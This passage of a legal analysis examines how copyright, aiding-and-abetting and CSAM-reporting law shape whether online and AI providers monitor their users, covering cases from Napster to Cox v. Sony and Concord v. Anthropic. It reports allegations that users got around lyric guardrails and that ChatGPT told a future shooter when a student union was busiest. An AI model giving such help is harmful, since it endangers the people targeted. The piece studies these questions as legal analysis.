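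Posner added that encryption has legitimate uses, including privacy, and that offering it does not by itself make a service liable. The decision is therefore weak authority against a general-purpose AI service that encrypts chats so that it cannot read them. It also came eight years before Global-Tech set a stricter test for willful blindness. Aimster would probably have met that test too, since it believed its users were infringing and deliberately avoided learning the details, but only because infringement was so common there that a belief about users in general was also a belief about nearly every one of them.

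Posner also suggested that a service with substantial lawful uses should have to show that reducing infringement would have been disproportionately costly. The Supreme Court never adopted this test, which resembles negligence and would have rewarded monitoring wherever monitoring was cheap.

Grokster and StreamCast removed the index instead. Their software let users' computers search one another directly, so neither company had a list of files to check. The Ninth Circuit cleared them in 2004 because the companies learned of particular infringements only when they could no longer do anything about them. So after Napster, a company could escape liability by giving up the ability to see what users were doing. The two companies may have had other reasons for the design, since a network without central servers is cheap to run and the earliest such networks appeared before the Napster ruling.

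The Supreme Court reversed unanimously in 2005. It held that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement is liable for the infringement that follows, a theory called inducement. A study for the film studios had found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted, but the Court relied on evidence of purpose. Both companies had tried to attract Napster's former users, made no attempt to filter copyrighted files, and earned advertising revenue that grew with use. StreamCast had also blocked the internet addresses of outsiders it thought were trying to monitor infringement on its network.

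A footnote barred courts from finding a company contributorily liable merely because it took no steps to prevent infringement, if there was no other evidence of intent. A failure to filter or monitor could therefore only strengthen other evidence against a company. A company that kept piracy out of its advertising and internal emails had little to fear under this theory from not monitoring its users.

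### The safe harbor and Viacom v. YouTube

Congress had already written a separate rule for online services in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. The law's safe harbor protects a service from damages for its users' infringement if the service meets certain conditions. A company that only provides internet access mainly has to adopt and reasonably implement a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". A host such as YouTube needs the same policy. It must also promptly remove infringing material once it receives a valid notice from the copyright owner, has actual knowledge of the infringement, or has "red flag" knowledge, which means awareness of facts that make the infringement apparent.

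The statute does not require a service to look for infringement. The congressional committee that settled the final text wrote that it did not intend to discourage monitoring, and that a service should not lose the safe harbor solely because it had a monitoring program. But what a service learns from monitoring still counts as knowledge under the statute. A host whose screeners find a pirated film has to remove it or lose protection for that film, while a host without screeners can usually wait for the owner to complain.

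This penalty is small, because a host that learns of an infringement can usually delete the file in seconds. An AI provider that suspects a user of planning violence has no equally simple remedy. In 2007 YouTube introduced Content ID, which compares uploads with reference files that copyright owners supply. Owners can block a match or take a share of its advertising revenue. The safe harbor did not stop the largest video host from monitoring uploads on a very large scale, though YouTube had strong commercial reasons to do so and the media company Viacom was suing it for more than a billion dollars.

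That lawsuit produced evidence that the rule had discouraged a simpler kind of monitoring. In September 2005, YouTube users could click a link to flag a video as copyrighted. According to emails that Viacom put before the court, YouTube's co-founder Chad Hurley asked his colleagues to remove the link. He worried that YouTube could be liable if it left up a flagged video, and thought it better to leave copyright owners responsible for sending notices. This evidence is unusually direct because an executive gave liability for knowledge as his reason for ending a source of flags. But it concerns one decision by a startup in its first year, about user reports rather than the company's own screening.

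In 2012 the federal appeals court in New York decided what a host has to know before it loses the safe harbor. Viacom argued that general awareness of widespread infringement counts as red-flag knowledge. The court held that both actual and red-flag knowledge must concern specific infringing material. Actual knowledge depends on what the host subjectively knew, and red-flag knowledge on whether the host was aware of facts that would have made the specific infringement obvious to a reasonable person.

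YouTube employees had estimated that 75% to 80% of the videos people watched contained copyrighted material, but the court held that such estimates were not enough to show knowledge of particular infringing clips. A 2006 report by another co-founder, Jawed Karim, was more damaging to YouTube's defense because it named well-known television shows whose clips were still on the site. The court sent the case back because a jury could have found that YouTube knew of particular infringing clips. It also held that willful blindness can establish knowledge of specific infringements, but that courts may not turn the doctrine into a duty to monitor. YouTube won again in the trial court in 2013, and the parties settled the following year.

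A host could therefore safely commission a study of what percentage of its videos were infringing, but it took a risk if an employee wrote down the titles of the infringing ones, even though it needed those titles to know what to remove.

The Ninth Circuit created a further risk in 2017, in a case against the blogging site LiveJournal. The safe harbor for hosts covers material that a service stores "at the direction of a user". Moderators of a celebrity-gossip community on the site reviewed every submission and published about a third of them. A photo agency sued over 20 photographs, and the court held that a jury could treat the moderators as LiveJournal's agents and the posts as the company's own. The reasoning resembles that in Prodigy, but these moderators were selecting celebrity news for its interest, and a host that screened only for illegal material would probably have kept its protection.

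### What the Supreme Court decided in Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications sells internet access to about 6 million subscribers. It can tell which account an internet address belongs to, but not who in a household or coffee shop was using the connection. Sony and other music companies hired a firm called MarkMonitor to find people sharing their songs and trace each one to an internet address. Over about two years MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices.

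The parties disagreed about how seriously Cox took infringement notices. According to the US Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), Cox said it sent a warning after the second notice about an account, then cut off access until the subscriber responded, and considered termination after 13 notices. It claimed that this system ended 98% of the infringement identified in the notices. Sony replied that Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also quoted employees who did not want to act on the notices because Cox would lose subscribers' payments. Both sides' figures could be correct if most subscribers stopped after a warning and Cox tolerated those who didn't.

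Cox could not use the safe harbor because, in an earlier case brought by the music publisher BMG, courts had found that it did not reasonably implement its own policy on repeat infringers. In that case, Cox had also avoided learning what BMG's agent alleged by setting its system to delete every notice from the agent unread, after objecting to the settlement offers in them.

In Sony's case, a jury found Cox liable for willfully infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or just under $100,000 per work. The appeals court threw out the vicarious claim because Cox had received no direct financial benefit from the infringement, and it ordered damages recalculated. But it upheld contributory liability, reasoning that it is enough to supply a product knowing the recipient will use it to infringe.

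On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court rejected that rule. Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or tailored its service to it. Inducement requires specific acts that actively encourage infringement, as in Grokster. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Internet access, like the Betamax, has such uses, so Cox had not tailored its service to infringement. Cox had not encouraged infringement either, and its warnings and suspensions helped to show this.

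The majority presented its ruling as applying the older cases, quoting the Betamax opinion on constructive knowledge and the Grokster footnote on failing to prevent infringement. Both quotations support the result, but neither case involved a service that kept supplying a customer after learning that the customer had infringed. Lower courts had treated this difference as important at least since Napster. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a law firm's summary, concluded that the ruling upended decades of lower-court decisions approving knowledge-based liability.

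### Whether providers will stop policing

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win because it had not intended to aid infringement, but she objected to the majority's rule. Grokster had expressly left open other common-law theories of liability, she wrote, and the majority ruled them out without explaining why. She also argued that the decision made the safe harbor obsolete. Congress had offered providers protection in return for taking reasonable steps against infringement, but a provider that faces no liability has little need for that protection. Cox's own lawyer had conceded at argument that under such a rule the safe harbor would do nothing.

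She gave the example of a customer who tells a provider that he needs a new connection because a more scrupulous company cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the provider can sign him up without risk. It can also abandon its warning system.

The majority replied that the DMCA only creates defenses and does not make anyone liable for serving a known infringer. It cited the statute's provision that failing to qualify for the safe harbor "shall not bear adversely" on a provider's other defenses. This is a fairly strong answer about what the statute means. Sotomayor herself noted that Congress acted in 1998 without knowing how far secondary liability extended, and it makes sense to protect companies against a liability that courts might impose. But the majority did not dispute her prediction about what providers would do.

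Her prediction is plausible for a company like Cox. Suppose a subscriber pays $1,000 a year, and the provider receives notices alleging that his connection was used to infringe ten songs. Statutory damages for willful infringement can reach $150,000 per work, so under the old rule, the provider risked as much as $1.5 million by keeping him as a customer. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the full award meant an expected loss of $1,500, more than he pays in a year. After the ruling, that chance is close to zero unless the provider encouraged him to infringe, so the provider makes more money by keeping him.

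The old rule did not penalize monitoring in this case, because Cox's knowledge came from MarkMonitor's notices, much as AOL's came from Zeran. Holding Cox liable for ignoring those notices would have given it a reason to act on them, although BMG's case shows that it could also respond by refusing to read them. The Court could have kept liability only for infringements reported to providers, as the court in Zeran also could have done. Instead, it removed liability both for reported infringements and for those that providers find themselves.

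In copyright, knowledge alone no longer makes a provider contributorily liable for its users' infringement. For a provider's own monitoring, the effect is close to moving from the actual-knowledge rule in the earlier table to the intent rule. Monitoring also no longer gives a provider much protection, because one that ignores its users is now about as safe from a contributory claim as one that polices them.

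Monitoring still has some legal value. Cox's enforcement helped show that it had not induced infringement, and after Grokster, a company with incriminating emails is still better off if it has a filter. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) advises that product design and internal and external messages will now be critical to assessing a provider's risk. Vicarious liability also survives, because the Court declined to review that part of the case. It could matter to a service that earns more when people infringe, though less to one like Cox that charges for access regardless of what its subscribers do.

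Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* predicts that most providers will keep following the DMCA for an extra layer of protection. Soon after the Cox ruling, however, Google dropped its safe harbor defense in a lawsuit by textbook publishers, who had accused it of profiting from advertisements for counterfeit books. The judge then decided that the publishers no longer needed to see infringement notices that other copyright owners had sent to Google, as Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Cox' Pivot Moots Publishers' Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026) reported. A company that claims the safe harbor has to open its enforcement records to the plaintiff, so giving up the claim let Google keep those notices out of the case. This was a litigation tactic, and it does not show that Google removed any less material.

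### Guardrails as evidence in Concord v. Anthropic

Copyright owners have sued AI developers mainly for copying their works to train models. Several added a contributory infringement claim over chatbots reproducing the text of songs or articles when users ask for them. Before the Cox ruling, two federal courts applied different standards for what a developer had to know about such requests.

Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic, alleging that its model, Claude, reproduced their song lyrics. The court dismissed the contributory infringement claim in March 2025 because, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers' AI Copyright Suit* (2025), the publishers had not established that third-party users infringed or that Anthropic knew they did. The publishers filed an amended complaint a month later, and in October the court allowed the claim to proceed (US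 District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*, 2025). Judge Eumi Lee applied the standard from Napster, under which an online service must have actual knowledge of specific infringing material to be liable.

The publishers offered five arguments that Anthropic had the required knowledge, and Lee found the one about its guardrails sufficient. Guardrails are measures meant to stop Claude from reproducing lyrics. The publishers alleged that Anthropic built them after detecting specific infringements, and that it collected users' prompts and Claude's replies, including copied lyrics, to improve them. They also alleged that Anthropic received a notice each time a prompt triggered a guardrail, and that it had studied when the guardrails failed and how users got around them. Lee held that, on these allegations, Anthropic had actual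 knowledge of specific infringements.

So a court did accept both guardrails and records of prompts as evidence of knowledge. The same publishers had also asked for an order requiring Anthropic to put effective guardrails in place, according to BakerHostetler's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*. This put Anthropic in an awkward position, because the publishers could accuse it of doing nothing about their lyrics if it had no guardrails, but could use any guardrails it did have as evidence of knowledge.

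The ruling is limited evidence because Lee had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, and Anthropic denied them. She did not find that any employee had read a prompt or a notice, so the order leaves open whether an automated flag that nobody opens counts as knowledge. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, the publishers would also have had to show that Anthropic kept providing access to the infringing works when it could have taken "simple measures" to prevent further damage. Good guardrails would have helped Anthropic on that point, but its motion challenged only the knowledge element.

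### The New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI

The New York court reached a similar result without relying on monitoring. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and two other groups of news publishers brought similar suits. They argued that if users were the infringers when a model reproduced an article, the two companies had contributed to the infringement. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York allowed these claims to proceed (*Opinion*, 2025).

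The companies asked for the Ninth Circuit's standard, but Stein applied the one used in New York, which required that a defendant knew or had reason to know of the infringement. The publishers had to show more than a general awareness that some users might infringe, but they did not have to show that the companies knew of specific infringements. They could point to widely publicized reports of people extracting copyrighted text, and to public statements about disagreements within OpenAI over copyright. The Times had also told the companies that their tools infringed its work. Stein thought the companies at least had reason to investigate. His reasoning on knowledge did not mention guardrails or stored prompts.

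In December, Stein (2025) applied the same reasoning in *Opinion & Order* to the publisher Ziff Davis's suit against OpenAI. Publicity and examples of copied text were again enough to suggest actual or constructive knowledge.

The contrast between the two courts fits the theory well. In California, the publishers needed specific knowledge, and Anthropic's alleged monitoring provided it. In New York, a company that did no monitoring would still have had reason to know, so it would have gained little by avoiding it. But two early rulings on different complaints cannot establish a pattern, and Lee might have accepted one of the publishers' other arguments if Anthropic had kept no records.

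OpenAI and Microsoft also invoked the Betamax decision, since their models have many lawful uses. Stein answered in part that Sony had no further contact with its buyers, whereas the AI companies have an "ongoing relationship" with the people whose prompts their models answer. He added that the companies had allegedly built their products from the publishers' works, whereas a video recorder is sold with no films in it. The first distinction, between a seller and a service, lost most of its importance when the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, which had an ongoing relationship with all its subscribers.

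### What has happened to the AI claims since Cox

Plaintiffs dropped most of the contributory claims within a few months. In April 2026, Concord Music Group dropped its contributory and vicarious claims against Anthropic in the lyrics case (*Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III With Prejudice*, 2026). The notice gives no reason. The Cox ruling is the obvious explanation for dropping the contributory claim, but it did not change vicarious liability, so the publishers may also have wanted a simpler case.

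In a second suit, about Anthropic's downloading of pirated books, Concord moved its contributory claim from the company to two founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann. *After Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* (2026), a post on the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, suggested that the publishers wanted to focus on the founders' intent. An intent rule gives plaintiffs a reason to look for individuals with revealing emails or testimony, which are much better evidence of intent than records of what users typed.

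The Times dropped its claim about users in June, explaining in *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026) that the Supreme Court had changed the standard during the case. It tried to keep a different claim, that Microsoft had induced OpenAI's own copying and had given OpenAI tools tailored to infringement. In August, Stein refused to let the Times add these theories because it had not shown good cause for changing its complaint so late. His order, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), also permanently dismissed the claims about users. Another newspaper group, Advance Local, had abandoned its contributory claim in July.

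Because of these withdrawals, the courts in the Concord and Times cases never decided whether a chatbot provider that knows of a user's infringement meets the new intent test. Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, has cited the Cox ruling in asking a California court to narrow a suit by Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios reply that the ruling still allows claims of intentionally promoting infringement. Zvi Rosen, a law professor who had supported Sony in the Supreme Court, told MLex that contributory claims are weaker but still possible.

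Unlike Cox, AI developers also face claims of direct infringement, which require no proof of knowledge. Cox only carried its subscribers' files, whereas a model generates the text a user receives, so a court may find that the developer made the infringing copy itself. The direct claims in the lyrics case continued after the publishers dropped the others, and Lee scheduled a hearing for October 2026 on infringement and fair use, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*.

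Knowledge can still make direct infringement more expensive. Statutory damages are ordinarily capped at $30,000 per work, but the cap rises to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Records showing that a developer knew its model was reproducing a song could help prove willfulness. Stored conversations are also evidence of the copying. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the news publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, so they could search for reproductions of their articles.

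## Twitter, Smith and Wesson and Florida State: aiding and abetting

The Cox ruling covers only copyright, so victims of a shooting planned with a chatbot would have to sue the chatbot's provider under other laws. One possible claim is aiding and abetting, which means consciously taking part in another person's wrongdoing to help it succeed. A driver who takes a robber to a bank aids and abets the robbery only if he knows what the robber plans to do there.

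To hold a defendant liable for aiding and abetting, courts usually require proof that someone else committed a wrong and that the defendant knew about it and gave substantial help. This test is harder to apply to a company that sells the same service to everyone and knows that some customers misuse it. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for such companies in 2023 and 2025.

### Twitter v. Taamneh

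On New Year's Day 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub, and ISIS claimed responsibility. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal statute that lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who knowingly gave substantial assistance to an attack. They alleged that ISIS had used the platforms for years to recruit and raise money, that the companies' algorithms promoted its posts, and that the companies knew this and removed too little of its content. They did not allege that ISIS had planned the nightclub attack on the platforms.

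The Court weighed knowledge and assistance together. A court can more readily infer that a defendant meant the wrong to succeed when the help was direct and unusual, so a plaintiff who shows only routine and remote help needs much stronger evidence of that intent. The relatives' case was weak on both knowledge and assistance. The companies knew in general that ISIS was among their users, but they gave it no "special treatment", and little connected their services to this attack. Leaving the accounts open was inaction, which rarely counts as aiding unless some other law imposes a duty to act, and the relatives had identified no such duty.

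The Twitter plaintiffs also argued that the companies had in effect aided every ISIS attack. The Court accepted that such a claim is possible, but only for help that is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". The leading example is Halberstam v. Welch (1983), in which a woman lived with a burglar for five years and kept the accounts for his sales of stolen goods. When he killed a man during a burglary, the court held her liable for the death, even though she had not known about that burglary. An AI provider that spent months adapting a model to a fraud ring's scripts would be in a similar position and might be liable for frauds it never heard about, unlike a provider that merely had fraudsters among its subscribers.

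The Court also counted in the platforms' favor that they seemed to carry most posts without inspecting them. Google allegedly reviewed and approved ISIS videos before sharing advertising revenue with the people who posted them. The claim against it still failed because the relatives had not alleged how many videos it approved or how much it paid, which might have been as little as $50. So reviewing content does not by itself make a company liable for aiding and abetting, but a company that reviews nothing has a simpler defense.

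### Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos

Mexico sued several American gun companies over weapons that drug cartels had used there. A 2005 federal law bars most suits against gun companies for crimes that other people commit with their guns. It makes an exception for a company that knowingly broke a gun law, and Mexico argued that the manufacturers had done so by aiding dealers who sold illegally to traffickers.

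The Court had little doubt that some illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not identified any particular sale that they aided. It accused all of them of helping an unknown number of unidentified dealers, and the Court held that an accusation that general required pervasive, systemic and culpable help. The manufacturers treated lawful and unlawful dealers alike, and they sold to independent distributors, who supplied the dealers. In the US Supreme Court's Cox decision, Justice Sotomayor summarized the ruling as finding that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers knew, or even could learn, which dealers were supplying the cartels.

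A manufacturer that audited its dealers might learn which ones were rogue, and would then lose part of its defense. It might still win. Justice Kagan, who wrote the opinion, doubted that merely selling to a known rogue dealer could ever count as aiding and abetting. She also gave little weight to the manufacturers' failure to restrict how dealers sold their guns, because that was inaction. The ruling gave manufacturers no reason to start auditing, but doing so may add little to their legal risk.

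### Why it mattered that Cox did not know who infringed

Sotomayor thought the Court should have asked whether Cox aided and abetted its subscribers' infringement. That requires intent, but she explained that tort law can treat a person as intending a result he does not want, if he acts while substantially certain that his act will cause it. In her example, someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it. A court could find that he intended to aid the shooting even if he hoped it would not happen. On this view, sufficiently specific knowledge can prove intent.

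Sotomayor thought Cox's knowledge was not specific enough, because the notices identified connections and not people. After three notices about a family's home, Cox could be substantially certain that somebody would infringe there again. But it still could not tell whether the infringer was a particular member of the family or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password, and Sotomayor called this gap "fatal" to the claim.

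This part of her reasoning is not entirely convincing. Someone who leaves a gun in a house, certain that a family member will shoot a person with it, seems about as blameworthy as someone who also knows which family member will do it. But if courts follow her reasoning, not knowing the wrongdoer's identity is a valuable defense.

An AI provider starts with a much smaller gap, because usually only one person uses an account and the provider receives everything he types. Monitoring can close the rest of the gap. If a reviewer reads that a named user plans to shoot his former partner on Friday, the provider knows who is planning what. Only one other justice joined Sotomayor's opinion, but plaintiffs can use it to argue that this kind of knowledge amounts to intent.

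Most flags are far less certain than that. Suppose 100 of a provider's million users are planning violence. Its classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. Human reviewers then dismiss 99% of the false flags and uphold 90% of the true ones, which leaves 81 dangerous users and about 100 harmless ones. Even an upheld flag is more likely to be wrong than right. The provider knows of a serious risk from each of these users, which matters for negligence and recklessness, but it is not substantially certain about any of them unless the conversation is unusually explicit.

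### Keeping a flagged user or banning him

Even if the conversation is that explicit and the provider leaves the account open, the provider can still argue that it gave this user only the routine service it gives everyone. The Court in Taamneh thought that a telephone company does not normally aid the drug deals its customers arrange by phone, and Kagan's doubt about known rogue dealers also supports the argument.

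A chatbot fits this argument less well than a telephone or a social network. The platforms in Taamneh mostly stood back once their systems were running, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer to every question. If a user planning a shooting asks when a building is most crowded and the chatbot answers, the provider's product has contributed to his plan. Courts have not settled whether an answer that no employee chose is the provider's own affirmative act, but it looks more like one than leaving a post online does. Helping the same user with chemistry homework would not assist the shooting, even if the provider knew about his plan.

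The provider also has to know about the plan when it gives the help. In Rosemond v. United States, a 2014 criminal case about an armed drug deal, the Supreme Court required an accomplice to have known about the gun early enough to walk away. By the same reasoning, if a reviewer first reads a conversation on Tuesday, that does not make the provider an aider for an answer the model gave on Monday. Only answers given after the review count. A provider can therefore avoid most of the risk by acting quickly on what its reviewers find. Unfortunately, it can also avoid most of the risk by reviewing slowly, since a provider that takes a month to read flagged conversations may know nothing specific during that month.

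The risk is greatest if the provider investigates a flagged account and then restores it or lifts a restriction, because that is a deliberate act concerning one user and looks much more like special treatment.

State law may be stricter on providers. Taamneh interpreted a federal statute, and state courts do not have to follow it in ordinary tort cases. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, an appeals court held in 2005 that a bank's ordinary transactions can count as substantial assistance if the bank actually knows they are helping a customer commit a specific wrong. If courts apply that rule to chatbots, routine service could count as substantial assistance when the provider knows what the user is planning. The aiding-and-abetting claims over the Tumbler Ridge shooting may test this.

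A provider that bans the user is much safer under either approach. It has stopped helping him, and the ban is evidence that it did not want him to succeed. Cox's warnings and suspensions helped Cox in the same way. His victims could still complain that the provider did not call the police, but liability for that omission would require a separate duty to act. If the user returns under another name, the provider does not know it is serving him until it connects the two accounts.

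In the invented example, the provider detected 60 harmful users and failed to stop ten. Suppose it banned eight of those ten, who came back with new accounts, and its model kept helping the other two after a reviewer had read their plans. If a court held it liable for those two, it would pay $2 million in damages and $5 million for monitoring, or $7 million in total. That is less than half of the $15 million it would pay under the actual-knowledge rule, but $2 million more than under the intent rule. Aiding-and-abetting liability does penalize monitoring, but mainly for providers that find misuse and keep helping the users responsible.

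### The lawsuits over the Florida State shooting

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two men at Florida State University in Tallahassee and wounded several other people. Police arrested Phoenix Ikner, a student there. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty, as PBS reported in May 2026.

That month Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the men, sued OpenAI in federal court. According to her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Ikner had talked with ChatGPT for months about his loneliness, guns and earlier school shootings. He allegedly asked how many victims it takes for a shooting to make national news, and when the student union was busiest. ChatGPT allegedly said weekday lunchtimes from 11:30, and the shooting began just before noon. The complaint alleges that on the same day he asked what would happen if there were a shooting at the university.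 A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a second federal suit against OpenAI and its affiliates, as Sutton (2026) reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

Joshi sued OpenAI for negligence, selling a defective product and negligent entrustment, but not for aiding and abetting. Negligent entrustment means supplying something to someone the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously. Leaving out an aiding claim makes sense after Taamneh, because she also alleges that ChatGPT never flagged the conversations for human review. If that is true, probably nobody at OpenAI knew about them before the shooting, and an aiding claim would fail for lack of knowledge. She instead alleges the failure to flag them as part of OpenAI's negligence.

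OpenAI has admitted much less, telling WPTV that after learning of the shooting, it identified an account it believed to be the suspect's and shared this information with the police. It denies wrongdoing. In a motion to dismiss Joshi's suit, it argued that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plan and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

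OpenAI's ability to find the account afterwards does not refute this argument, because looking up a suspect named in the news is easier than finding him beforehand, without false flags, among all the users who ask about guns or feel lonely. Showing that OpenAI did not know would defeat an allegation of aiding and abetting. It may not defeat a negligence claim, because a company that would have known with reasonable monitoring can be at fault for not knowing. If Joshi's account of the last conversations is accurate, it is hard to accept that OpenAI could not have known, though it could still win if it owed her husband no duty.

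By mid-October 2026, the court had not decided any of this, and Joshi was arguing that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### Florida's criminal investigation and civil suit

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, after prosecutors read the chat logs. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites a state law under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as responsible as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would face murder charges.

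He conceded to reporters that ChatGPT is not a person, Newsday reported. Prosecutors therefore have to find the necessary intent among the people at OpenAI. Under Florida's standard jury instructions, an accomplice must have consciously intended the crime to happen and done or said something meant to bring it about. A company can be guilty of a crime through its employees, but if no employee saw the conversations, it is hard to see who at OpenAI could have intended this shooting. The state would also have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, whereas Joshi has to show only that her case is more likely true than not.

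Prosecutors could instead accuse OpenAI of its own recklessness, which does not require intent to help the gunman. Just Security describes two such prosecutions. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto fuel tank fire, alleging that executives had known about the design flaw. The jury acquitted the company. In California, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder after her dogs killed a neighbor. She had ignored repeated warnings, and the dogs had been out of control or threatened people and other dogs about 30 times.

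Recklessness depends on awareness of a risk, so prosecutors could use a provider's monitoring records to help convict it. Just Security nevertheless advises AI companies that they are best protected if they monitor actively and respond promptly to credible warnings. This is good advice for a provider that can act on its flags, but a provider that leaves hundreds of alarming flags unanswered accumulates the sort of warnings that Knoller ignored. Suppressing such information is also risky. In the Backpage case, the government's evidence of intent included the company's limit on how many alerts it sent to the national center for missing children.

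In the Florida investigation, prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats to harm others and on reporting crimes to the police, including any changes over about two years. These documents could show what dangers the company had recognized and how it chose to respond. Federal prosecutors seem less interested in such cases. In a 2025 speech about digital assets, a senior Justice Department official said that developers of neutral tools should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse if they had no criminal intent, but that policy does not bind Florida.

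Florida's civil suit, filed in June 2026, instead seeks damages under the state's law against unfair and deceptive trade practices, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. Such a claim depends mainly on how a company treated consumers and what it told them, so the state does not have to prove that OpenAI knew what any particular user was planning. In September, the state also asked the judge to halt OpenAI's development of new models until the company adds safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*).

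The same month, Uthmeier proposed a law that would impose fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. The proposal may mean he doubts that existing criminal law reaches OpenAI. Its effect on monitoring would depend on the mental state it requires. If the chatbot's role in the crime were enough for liability, a company could not defend itself by saying it never looked for misuse, though it would still have a reason to keep few records. If prosecutors had to prove that the company knew about the user's plan, the law would mostly threaten companies that review the conversations their systems flag.

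## Child abuse images: a duty to report without a duty to search

Federal law already imposes a knowledge-triggered duty on providers for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A provider must report such material once it learns of it on its service, but does not have to search for it. Social networks, storage services and AI developers all face this rule, and many publish how often they report, so it is possible to see what companies do when the law lets them choose whether to search.

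### What providers must report

Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires a provider to report an apparent offense "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of it (Counsel Stack, *Reporting requirements of providers*). The report goes to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that runs a national CyberTipline and passes reports on to the police. The duty originally covered sexual images and videos of children. According to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call*, the REPORT Act of 2024 added child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which someone approaches a child for sex. A provider that learns only that someone may be planning an offense involving sexual images of children is allowed to report it but does not have to.

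The REPORT Act also raised the fines for a provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report. The maximum for a first failure was $150,000. According to PolicyRisk, it is now $850,000 for a service with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for a smaller one, and the maximums for repeat failures are $1 million and $850,000, respectively. Providers must also keep the reported material for a year. But the statute does not require them to monitor users, read their communications or search for offenses.

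The reporting duty resembles an actual-knowledge rule, which should discourage monitoring, but it probably does so only slightly because complying costs little. In the invented example, the provider paid $15 million under the actual-knowledge rule because it owed damages for ten users whom it detected but failed to stop. Under the reporting statute, it would comply by reporting all 60 users it detected, whether or not anyone stopped them, and federal law protects it from most lawsuits over the reports themselves. It would pay $5 million for monitoring plus a small amount for filing, which is close to its cost under the intent rule. The duty does not reward providers for monitoring.

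### Why Congress did not require a search

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by a company that scans its own servers for its own reasons, so prosecutors can use what the company finds. If Congress ordered companies to scan, a defendant could argue that the company had searched his files on the government's behalf without a warrant, and ask the court to exclude the images. He would have some support from a 1989 case in which the Supreme Court applied the amendment to railroads that tested their crews for drugs under federal rules. He might still lose, because the Court found those tests reasonable.

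The clause saying that providers need not search helps prosecutors counter the argument that a provider who scans is acting as a government agent. In United States v. Stevenson, a federal appeals court held in 2013 that a duty to report does not by itself make a provider a government agent when it chooses to scan.

United States v. Ackerman (2016) shows how easily a private search can lead to a government one. AOL's software checked users' attachments against hashes (digital fingerprints) of known abuse images. It stopped an email from Walter Ackerman because one of the four attached images matched. AOL forwarded the email unopened to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and viewed all four images. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, held that NCMEC was a government body or at least the government's agent, partly because Congress had given it special duties and powers. Opening the email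 was therefore a government search that went further than AOL's scan. Ackerman's conviction survived only because the courts later accepted that NCMEC had relied on the law in good faith.

The ruling did not concern AOL's own scan, which was voluntary. But if duties assigned by Congress can make a nonprofit part of the government, a federal order to scan could do the same to a provider.

Cases like Ackerman also give providers a reason to have staff review what their software finds. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that an investigator needed a warrant to open files that Google's software had matched but no employee had viewed. Two other appeals courts had taken a different view. If staff view the files first, the police can use the provider's report immediately, but the review also removes any doubt that the provider had actual knowledge. Courts have not clearly settled whether an automated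 match triggers the reporting duty if nobody opens the file.

### How much companies report

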